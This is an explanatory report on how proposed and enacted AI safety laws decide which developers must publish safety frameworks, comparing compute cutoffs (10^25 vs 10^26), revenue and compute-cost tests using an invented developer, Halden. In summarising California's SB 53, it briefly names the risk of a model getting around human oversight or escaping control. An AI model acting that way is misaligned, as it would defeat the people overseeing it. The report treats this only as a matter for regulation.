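# How Proposed Laws Decide Which AI Developers Must Publish Safety Frameworks

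## What a coverage threshold does

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The leading developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators in some places have since required it. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Members of Congress and of other state legislatures have proposed their own versions.

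Each of these laws needs a rule that says which developers must comply, called a coverage threshold. A developer that meets the threshold is a covered developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments. It finds broad agreement on what a developer should do, but much less on which developers and models the duties should cover.

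### The duty to publish

California's SB 53 shows what the duty involves, since New York and Illinois both drew on it. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has an unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A covered developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight.

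The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

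After publishing its framework, the developer must review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million after a first violation.

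The legislators did not say how much risk is acceptable. A developer that honestly follows a lax framework complies, so the duty works mainly by letting outsiders read the framework, compare it with others and check it against the developer's conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill, supports this approach. It argues that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms from a technology, and that voluntary disclosure had left them without enough information. It cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024, with averages of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about mitigations. It also concedes that transparency is often insufficient unless somebody verifies what the companies publish.

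### Why the law must say whom it binds

A statute that bound every "AI developer" would apply to students, hospital data teams and software firms that adapt someone else's model. Most of them would have nothing useful to write about bioweapons. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* points out that small drafting choices can determine whether a law applies to a handful of frontier model builders or to nearly any business that meaningfully modifies an AI system.

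In comments on a draft of the California experts' report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said a threshold should aim to set a clear, measurable and verifiable bar that correlates with the risk the policy addresses. California's SB 53 includes similar criteria for the yearly review of its definitions. Under these criteria, a developer should be able to tell whether the law will apply, ideally before it starts training. The determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it.

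These criteria conflict. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon comes close to measuring the danger itself, but nobody can run the test until the model exists, and experts may disagree about the result. Legislators have therefore mostly used a proxy that is easy to measure and tends to accompany danger, most commonly training compute.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes data and repeatedly adjusts these numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points.

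A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second. Running continuously for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The cutoff in most US bills is 10^26, more than 500,000 times as many. A developer with 50,000 of these chips would need over ten weeks at full speed to reach the cutoff, so it would not do so by accident.

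Heim and Koessler defend compute as a proxy by citing scaling laws, the finding across many experiments that models trained with more compute make fewer errors on their training task. Fewer errors tend to go with greater ability. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for evaluation. In their view, those evaluations should then determine which safeguards each model needs.

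Four rules are the reference points for later proposals. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government about models above 10^26 operations, report how they secured the weights and share safety test results. It did not require a public framework, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law kept the 10^26 threshold but requires a framework only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. (An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.) New York's legislators first combined 10^26 with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They then adopted California's rule in an amendment. The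 law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no test for the company itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers' main duties are to assess and mitigate risk and to report to the authorities. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the EU rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026.

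Outside those jurisdictions, Illinois has already enacted one of the main proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The other main state proposals are Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The main federal proposals are the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) covers, and a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. The AI developer Anthropic also offered legislators the Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a template.

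### A test of the model and a test of the company

California's rule, like most of the others, combines a test of the model, such as the compute used to train it, with a test of the company, such as its revenue. The model test is meant to identify technology that might be dangerous, while the company test spares developers who would struggle with the paperwork. SB 53's findings state this second purpose explicitly, saying the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

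The experts who advised California said that thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its headcount, may miss key players, and that training compute may be the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). LawAI also preferred compute to developer-level thresholds, though in combination with other measures. The legislators adopted a compute threshold and added a developer-level one.

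Whether a statute requires a developer to meet both tests ("and") or either one ("or") matters as much as the numbers in the tests. The table shows whether four versions of Halden, an invented developer, would have to publish a framework under each wording, using California's two figures.

| Largest model Halden has trained | Halden's revenue last year | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations | $700 million | Must publish | Must publish |
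| 3 × 10^26 operations | $40 million | Exempt | Must publish |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $700 million | Exempt | Must publish |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | Exempt | Exempt |

The version of Halden with the large model and $40 million in sales is a start-up that has spent its investors' money on training and has few customers yet. Its model used three times the threshold amount of computation, but it is exempt from California's framework duty because a developer must also meet the revenue threshold. SB 53 still puts lighter duties on every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Halden would have to publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

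A law that covers developers who meet either of two thresholds applies to every developer that a law requiring both would cover at the same figures, and usually to some more. It also keeps a developer covered until it meets neither threshold, whereas a law requiring both stops applying as soon as the developer misses one.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Because a threshold is a proxy, it will misclassify some developers. Over-inclusion means covering developers who pose little of the targeted risk. Suppose Halden, with $700 million in revenue and a modest model, sells only customer-service software. An "or" law would still require it to write a framework about weapons and loss of control. Halden would have to pay for staff and lawyers, and would be liable for any misleading statement in the framework. The public would learn almost nothing, and regulators would have another framework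 to review. Heim and Koessler expect this problem to grow under any fixed compute threshold, since cheaper computing lets less wealthy developers cross it.

Under-inclusion means missing developers who do pose the risk. A developer could then release a dangerous model without publishing how it manages the danger, leaving no account for anyone to hold it to. The public may also feel safer than it should. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be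 necessary.

Raising a cutoff, or requiring developers to meet a second test as well, reduces the number of developers covered unnecessarily but increases the number wrongly left out. These errors are hard to weigh politically because companies covered unnecessarily are identifiable and can quickly complain to their legislators, while the public bears the risk from those left out and may not notice it until an incident occurs.

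How many developers a threshold should cover depends on how heavy the duty is. A law that requires only publication can reasonably cover some developers needlessly, because a document written largely in-house costs little compared with training a frontier model. Illinois also requires covered developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which makes it more expensive to cover a developer needlessly. A threshold that suits one law may therefore be too wide or too narrow for another, even if both address the same risk.

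### Efficiency gains and company splitting

A threshold that sorts developers well on the day of enactment can stop doing so later, in two ways that bear on every design.

The first is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers get more capability from the same compute. If Halden had started a year later, with methods four times as efficient, it might have built an equally capable model with 7.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26, and a law with a 10^26 threshold would not have covered the model. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) also lists distillation, in which a developer trains a model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, among the developments that could make a compute threshold obsolete.

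Legislators anticipated this problem and provided for revising the thresholds. The EU's Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when algorithmic improvements or better hardware make that necessary. California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and it took public comments until June 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the thresholds.

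The other way to stay under the threshold is to split the company. Halden could put the team that trains its models in one company and the business that sells them in another. If the statute counted only the developer's own revenue, the training company would fall below $500 million and owe no framework, even though the model was the same. California and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prevent this simple version by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. If the two companies had different owners and a long-term contract, it would be harder to tell whether their revenue should be combined, because that depends on what counts as "control", which neither statute defines.

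## Training-compute cutoffs

The simplest coverage threshold is a set number of training operations. The law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than that number, whatever the company's size or revenue. Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act already used such thresholds when Heim and Koessler published the first full defence of the idea in 2024.

### The case for a compute cutoff

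Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, which may be too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that developers may not learn what a system can do until they have released it. By then somebody may have stolen the model or used it to do harm. A developer can estimate training compute earlier, and a regulator can ask for that estimate. It is likely to be careful, because a leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and Heim and Koessler point out that a company spending that much has a strong incentive to get the figure right.

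Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. A developer trying to stay below a limit on benchmark scores might lower its model's score without making the model much less useful. But with a given design and training method, using less compute generally produces a less capable model, which is also likely to be less dangerous. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry in *Beyond FLOPs* that developers will stop training just below the cutoff and release models that make more errors and show more bias than they would have with further training. A weaker model may make more everyday mistakes but also be less useful to someone building a weapon, and a law about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept that tradeoff.

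A compute cutoff also partly serves as a company test, because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in computing and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. At those prices, a 10^26 cutoff excludes nearly all universities and small firms, even if the law doesn't mention them.

The weakness of compute cutoffs is that they assume more compute leads to fewer errors, fewer errors to greater ability, and greater ability to more danger. Each step is imperfect. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but the risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

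This is why they want compute to serve only as a first filter, attached to cheap and reversible duties such as notifying the government or testing a model. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before they carry out a fuller risk assessment. A duty to publish a safety framework fits this advice fairly well, because the law uses compute only to select developers, who must then explain how they test their models and what they do about the results.

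### Calculating a run's compute

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from the previous section, rents 50,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Chips never reach their peak for a whole run, partly because they wait for data and for one another, so Halden achieves 40% of it. Engineers call this share utilisation. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

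50,000 chips × (2 × 10^15 operations per second) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

Halden would pass 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26, the usual US cutoff, on the 29th. At only 35% utilisation, it would finish the month below that cutoff, at about 9.1 × 10^25. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price that Heim and Koessler assumed for Nvidia's H100 chip, the rental would cost about $65 million, close to their $70 million estimate. Neither figure includes staff or computing outside the main run.

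The data centre's operator can check much of this because it knows how many chips Halden rented and for how long. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the operator can rule out any larger total. To tell whether Halden crossed 10^26, it also needs to know what fraction of full speed the chips averaged.

This check is weaker when a developer owns its data centre, since there is no outside operator to ask. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymised usage reports. He also describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

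### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It has no revenue or spending test, so it would cover the version of Halden with a large model and only $40 million in revenue, which California exempts from its framework duty. It would also cover a company that owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, even if another company trained it. The bill doesn't define substantial modification.

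The bill would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights. It would not require anyone to publish a safety framework. A developer that did not comply could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million per day. Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the department could classify its tests, and the bill requires it to report to the developers and to Congress, so the public would have less to read than under California's law.

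The bill bans release only for developers that refuse to take part, and it gives the department no power to block a model that does badly in its tests. So although compute is a crude measure to attach to such a heavy penalty, the cutoff still works as a filter for evaluation, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Handing over the weights is the more serious burden, since a leak from the government would expose the developer's most valuable asset.

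The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 figure, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. In mid-2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might give the bill enough influence for the committee to consider it, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

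### South Korea's rule

South Korea's compute cutoff took effect on January 22, 2026, with its AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the safety duties apply only to AI systems that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, apply cutting-edge technology, and are likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by the software trade group BSA, describes the last condition as also covering human life and physical safety.

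The second and third conditions make South Korea's rule narrower than a plain compute cutoff, and also less predictable and harder to apply. Halden can calculate its compute before it starts training, but whether its model will have a "widespread and significant impact" is a judgment on which Halden and the ministry might disagree.

Covered companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for managing them, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. These duties resemble the content of a safety framework, but companies do not have to publish anything. The minister can order a company to correct a violation or suspend the activity. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. This is far below the maximum penalties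 in California and New York. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, and will investigate only in exceptional cases during that time.

The rule may soon change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to improve the Act, and BSA, which belongs to the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion. In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice specifying how to count the compute. BSA asked the ministry to wait until the working group had finished.

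### Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26

South Korea's ministry considered the US cutoff when it set its own at 10^26 operations. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the choice as part of an effort to apply the law to as few companies as possible. The EU's cutoff is 10^25 operations.

No experiment established either the 10^25 or the 10^26 cutoff. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that nothing in the machine-learning literature shows that models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to be capable of catastrophic harm. In their account, supporters of California's vetoed bill chose that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn find that the EU and US authorities chose different figures without explaining their reasons in detail. The European Commission has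 said only that the capabilities of models above 10^25 "are not yet well enough understood" and that such models could pose systemic risks.

The EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 cutoff in Biden's executive order can be read as choices about which generation of models to examine. Heim and Koessler put the training compute of the most advanced models of 2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's cutoff therefore covered models that already existed, probably including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Biden's was meant for models that nobody had yet built. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above it.

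The argument for the higher cutoff is that it covers only the next generation of models, which is the hardest to predict and which only a few rich companies will build. Regulators can then concentrate on the models most likely to surprise them. A lower cutoff would also cover models at the 2024 frontier, some of which already showed early warning signs of dangerous abilities. A government might reasonably want to check a company's assurance that its model is safe, and to make sure that every developer at that level runs tests.

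Heim and Koessler think that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher cutoff. The EU imposes heavier duties than Biden's order but sets a lower cutoff, although it softens the effect by letting providers argue that their model poses no systemic risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule that does set a higher cutoff for the stricter requirement. The rule, which covers investment in Chinese technology companies, requires notice of certain deals involving AI systems above 10^23 operations and prohibits certain deals above 10^25.

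Publishing a framework is a fairly light duty, so this reasoning favours the lower cutoff, 10^25. However, the leading developers' training compute had been growing about fourfold per year. At that rate, a developer that passes 10^25 would pass 10^26 about 20 months later. Any fixed cutoff will eventually cover models well behind the frontier, and the choice between these two mainly affects how soon that happens.

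Heim and Koessler expect that regulators may need to lower a cutoff as well as raise it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also uses 10^26, would require a review at least every two years but would let regulators raise the figure, not lower it. If 10^26 turned out to miss dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. When Anthropic endorsed California's bill, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

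### What counts as training

Halden's calculation assumed one uninterrupted run, but real training has several stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text or other data from a very large collection. Developers then adjust it through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behavior that scored well.

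Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They say the scaling laws that justify a compute cutoff relate performance to pre-training compute, and that later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. The highest share they knew of among large models was 14%. They also object that counting later stages would mean recalculating the total for each version, since many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

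The second reason soon became weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in July 2025 that, after OpenAI's o1 made heavy use of reinforcement learning, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of total training compute and often expected the share to rise. Recent bills therefore include the later stages in the count. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. California's SB 53 uses almost the same wording. South Korea's draft notice counts "any training-related computation", including data pre-processing and fine-tuning.

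The choice of rule can determine whether a model exceeds the cutoff. Suppose Halden uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It also uses 1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model) and 1 × 10^25 on work it later discards.

| What the rule counts | Halden's total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler propose | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
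| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, which the FRONTIER Act names | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same plus synthetic data, which a recital in the EU's AI Act names | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of Halden's computing, including discarded work | 1.15 × 10^26 | Yes |

The new wording settles whether reinforcement learning counts. It also keeps the compute used for the earlier model in the total, so a developer cannot treat an upgrade as a new and much smaller project. Because it counts the changes that "the developer" makes, Halden would not have to track what its customers do with the model, which avoids part of the problem that Heim and Koessler raised.

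The wording does not make the total a better measure of ability. The studies that Heim and Koessler cite found that improvements after pre-training can raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If Halden gained that much from reinforcement learning that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the law would add only those operations to its total, so a large gain in ability would move Halden only slightly closer to the cutoff.

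The US bills don't settle how to count synthetic data. A company may run a large model for weeks to produce training examples for a smaller one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that computation belongs in the smaller model's total. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it. Because the bill lists what the total "includes", a regulator could argue that the list is incomplete and add synthetic data, while Halden could reply that producing data is not training. The EU's recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation.

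Compute spent on discarded work is harder to count. Training runs often fail partway, and developers restart them from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated portion should count twice, and whether to count an experimental technique that used a lot of compute but brought no improvement. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "original training run" leaves both questions open. South Korea's draft notice would let companies leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. This is sensible in principle, since wasted computation doesn't make a model more dangerous, but BSA complains that the notice never defines the phrase. The exclusion would give companies an incentive to claim that as much of their computation as possible contributed little.

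South Korea's draft also gives a company the full set of safety duties if its modification pushes someone else's model over the compute cutoff. BSA objects that a company that fine-tunes a model may know nothing about the original training data or test results. The company would have to assess risks from stages of development it wasn't involved in, while the original developer, whose model was below the cutoff, would have no duty under that provision.

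Future models may keep learning after release, which would make training harder to distinguish from use. If every operation performed for customers counted, an ordinary model with many users would eventually cross any cutoff, and the total would no longer indicate the model's ability. Under the US wording, updates that amount to fine-tuning or a substantial modification would probably count, but the wording includes no method for separating the computing used for those updates from the computing used to answer users.

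Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a case in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the cutoff. They ask whether the design's origin should make the new model covered, and what the answer should be if human researchers did much of the work. None of the counting rules addresses this case.

Heim and Koessler thought the finer details of measuring compute were not critical because training compute was growing so quickly, but they called the choice of which stages to count important. For Halden, that choice makes only a modest difference to when the law applies. The widest count is about 44% higher than the narrowest, or about three months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. If reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would delay coverage by about six months.

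The bigger risk is that companies close to the line will exploit the ambiguity. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing how companies train their models, at considerable expense and with little gain in safety. They also warn that states could interpret the rules differently, so that one state covers a model that another exempts. Nearly identical wording in California's law and the FRONTIER Act reduces this risk, but only for the stages it names. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's total spending on AI research or computing instead of counting operations per model.

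## Revenue and compute-cost tests

California, New York and Illinois all add a dollar threshold to the 10^26 cutoff. A revenue test measures what a company earned over a stated period. A compute-cost test measures what the computing used to train its models would cost at market prices. Both are meant to exempt smaller companies, but they exempt different ones. The results differ most for a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sold almost nothing, which may meet the compute-cost test but not the revenue test.

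### Why legislators add a dollar test

Writing a safety framework costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, spends $2 million a year on the staff and lawyers who write its framework and check that the company follows it. That is about 0.3% of its revenue if it takes in $700 million a year, and 5% if it takes in $40 million.

The compute cutoff already exempts most small firms, however, and a start-up that crosses it has probably raised the roughly $70 million needed for the training run. A $2 million burden is small by comparison. A revenue test adds protection for a small group of start-ups that can afford to train a frontier model but don't yet have many customers.

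The case for exempting low-revenue developers is stronger where the law requires more than publishing a document. Illinois will require an independent audit every year and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will charge each covered developer a share of the state's administrative costs. Cheaper computing also strengthens the case. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $10 million, many more companies would cross the compute cutoff, and a revenue test would exempt most of them.

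Revenue is also fairly easy to measure, because companies already record it for tax authorities and investors. S. 2630, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), repeats California's criteria that a threshold should be simple, possible to determine early and verifiable by outsiders. A revenue test meets the first two criteria, but outsiders can't easily verify the result because private companies rarely publish their accounts. Illinois will partly remedy this by requiring covered developers to file a disclosure statement and publishing a list of those that file. Outsiders will then know which companies accept that the law covers them, but they still won't be able to check the revenue of a private company missing from the list.

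### Illinois, Massachusetts and the federal draft

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company becomes a "large frontier developer" if, counting its affiliates, it had "annual gross revenues in excess of $500,000,000 in the preceding calendar year". Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. As in California, every frontier developer must publish short reports on new models and report critical safety incidents, but the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

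Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duty to publish a framework and the annual audits both start on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates. California's framework duty, which uses the same $500 million figure, is already in force, so the delay will matter mainly to a developer that California's law doesn't cover.

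The $500 million threshold counts all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify on its grocery sales. This makes sense if the purpose is to find companies that can afford to comply, but total sales are a poor measure of how large or dangerous a company's AI work is.

Massachusetts's S. 2630, which a joint committee of the legislature approved in October 2025, uses the same 10^26 cutoff and $500 million revenue test for the preceding calendar year. It replaced a January 2025 version that had a compute-cost test of $100 million. The Senate has since moved its frontier AI chapter into an economic development bill, which it passed in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the AI provisions. Anthropic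 supports them, while OpenAI would prefer every state to follow Illinois.

Before passing the bill, the Massachusetts Senate amended it to require large frontier developers to have outsiders evaluate their models at least every 120 days (*Senate No. 3224*, 2026). The amendment also moved the chapter's effective date six months earlier, to July 1, 2027. Evaluations that frequent would cost far more than producing a document, so Massachusetts has a better reason than California to exempt companies with little income.

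The proposal with the most tiers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. A "frontier developer" would need both a model above 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Above $500 million, the company would become a "large frontier developer".

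ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes the draft's requirements for each tier of developer. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on new models and report safety incidents. Only large frontier developers would have to publish a framework, within a year of enactment, and hire licensed auditors at least twice a year. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

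The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the state laws have no equivalent to the federal draft's $50 million floor. Halden, with $40 million in revenue and a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations, would owe short reports in Illinois but none under the federal draft. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Courts would have to decide how much of each state law the suspension covers, but the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most. Halden could therefore lose its state duties and have none under the draft.

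ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House or even leave committee. The FRONTIER Act, a later House bill, replaced the draft's revenue tiers with a test of spending on AI development.

### The delay in counting last year's revenue

All three revenue tests look back to the preceding calendar year, so they apply late to fast-growing companies. Suppose Halden has $100 million in revenue in 2026, passes $500 million for 2027 at the end of April, and finishes that year with $1.5 billion. Halden does not have to publish a framework in 2027 because the tests use its 2026 revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, eight months after passing $500 million. A company that passed $500 million in January would not be covered for almost a year.

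At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported for the leading developers, training compute would rise about two and a half times in those eight months. Halden could train and release a much larger model before it had to explain how it assesses the risks. Some duties start even later. Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days before it must hire an auditor, and the Massachusetts amendment allows 180 days before the first evaluation.

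The delay makes developers' duties more predictable. By January, Halden has a good idea whether it will be covered for the whole year, and a good month of sales can't change its duties halfway through a training run. Only a company with revenue very close to $500 million would have to wait for the previous year's accounts to find out. The rule also keeps a company covered for a while after its revenue falls. If Halden's revenue fell to $300 million in 2028, the framework requirement would still apply to it until the end of that year.

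Legislators could shorten the delay by counting revenue from the most recent 12 months instead. This would make it somewhat harder to predict when a company will be covered, but a growing company can usually tell in advance that its revenue will pass $500 million, and a publication deadline a few months after that would give it time to prepare.

### The compute-cost test

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require each "large developer" to publish a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. It defines large developers by the cost of the computing they use, rather than by revenue or a count of operations. A developer qualifies if it has trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) using at least $5 million of computing and, within the preceding 12 months, has developed one or more foundation models using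 at least $100 million of computing in total.

The bill values the computing at the "prevailing market prices of cloud computing in the United States" at the time the developer used it. Halden therefore couldn't lower its total by owning its chips or getting a discount from a cloud company that had invested in it. The method also works for a company that pays for computing in shares.

The $100 million compute-cost threshold is imprecise because cloud companies charge different prices for different chips and contract lengths, and the bill doesn't specify which price to use. At $1.80 per chip-hour, Halden's 30-day run from the previous section is worth about $65 million, so Halden would need another $35 million of training within the year to qualify. At $2.80, the same run would be worth just over $100 million, enough for Halden to qualify.

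As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so developers can use more computing power before reaching a dollar cutoff, without any action by legislators. This helps exclude companies that merely repeat old training runs at lower cost, whereas a fixed FLOP cutoff covers more of them every year. But a developer spending $90 million a year could train a more powerful model each year and remain exempt.

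The 12-month window avoids the calendar-year delay but creates another gap. If Halden spent $120 million on one model and then trained nothing large for over a year, it would no longer count as a large developer, even if millions of people still used the model.

Michigan's test can be traced to earlier bills in other states. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Its lower tier covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act used the same main test, but its lower tier covered distilled models with a compute cost of at least $5 million.

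CSIS thinks New York's legislators added the distillation tier, with its $5 million figure, because of DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released that model in January 2025 and had purportedly trained it for only $6 million. But the tier would have missed small, powerful models built without distillation, and New York eventually dropped it.

Michigan's version doesn't mention any technique. CSIS infers that its sponsors chose $5 million so that a model as cheap as R1 could qualify, and set the $100 million total to reflect the work behind such a model. DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments before the final training run, and its overall computing costs seem to have been much higher than $6 million. On this reading, the test covers a cheap model if its developer spends heavily.

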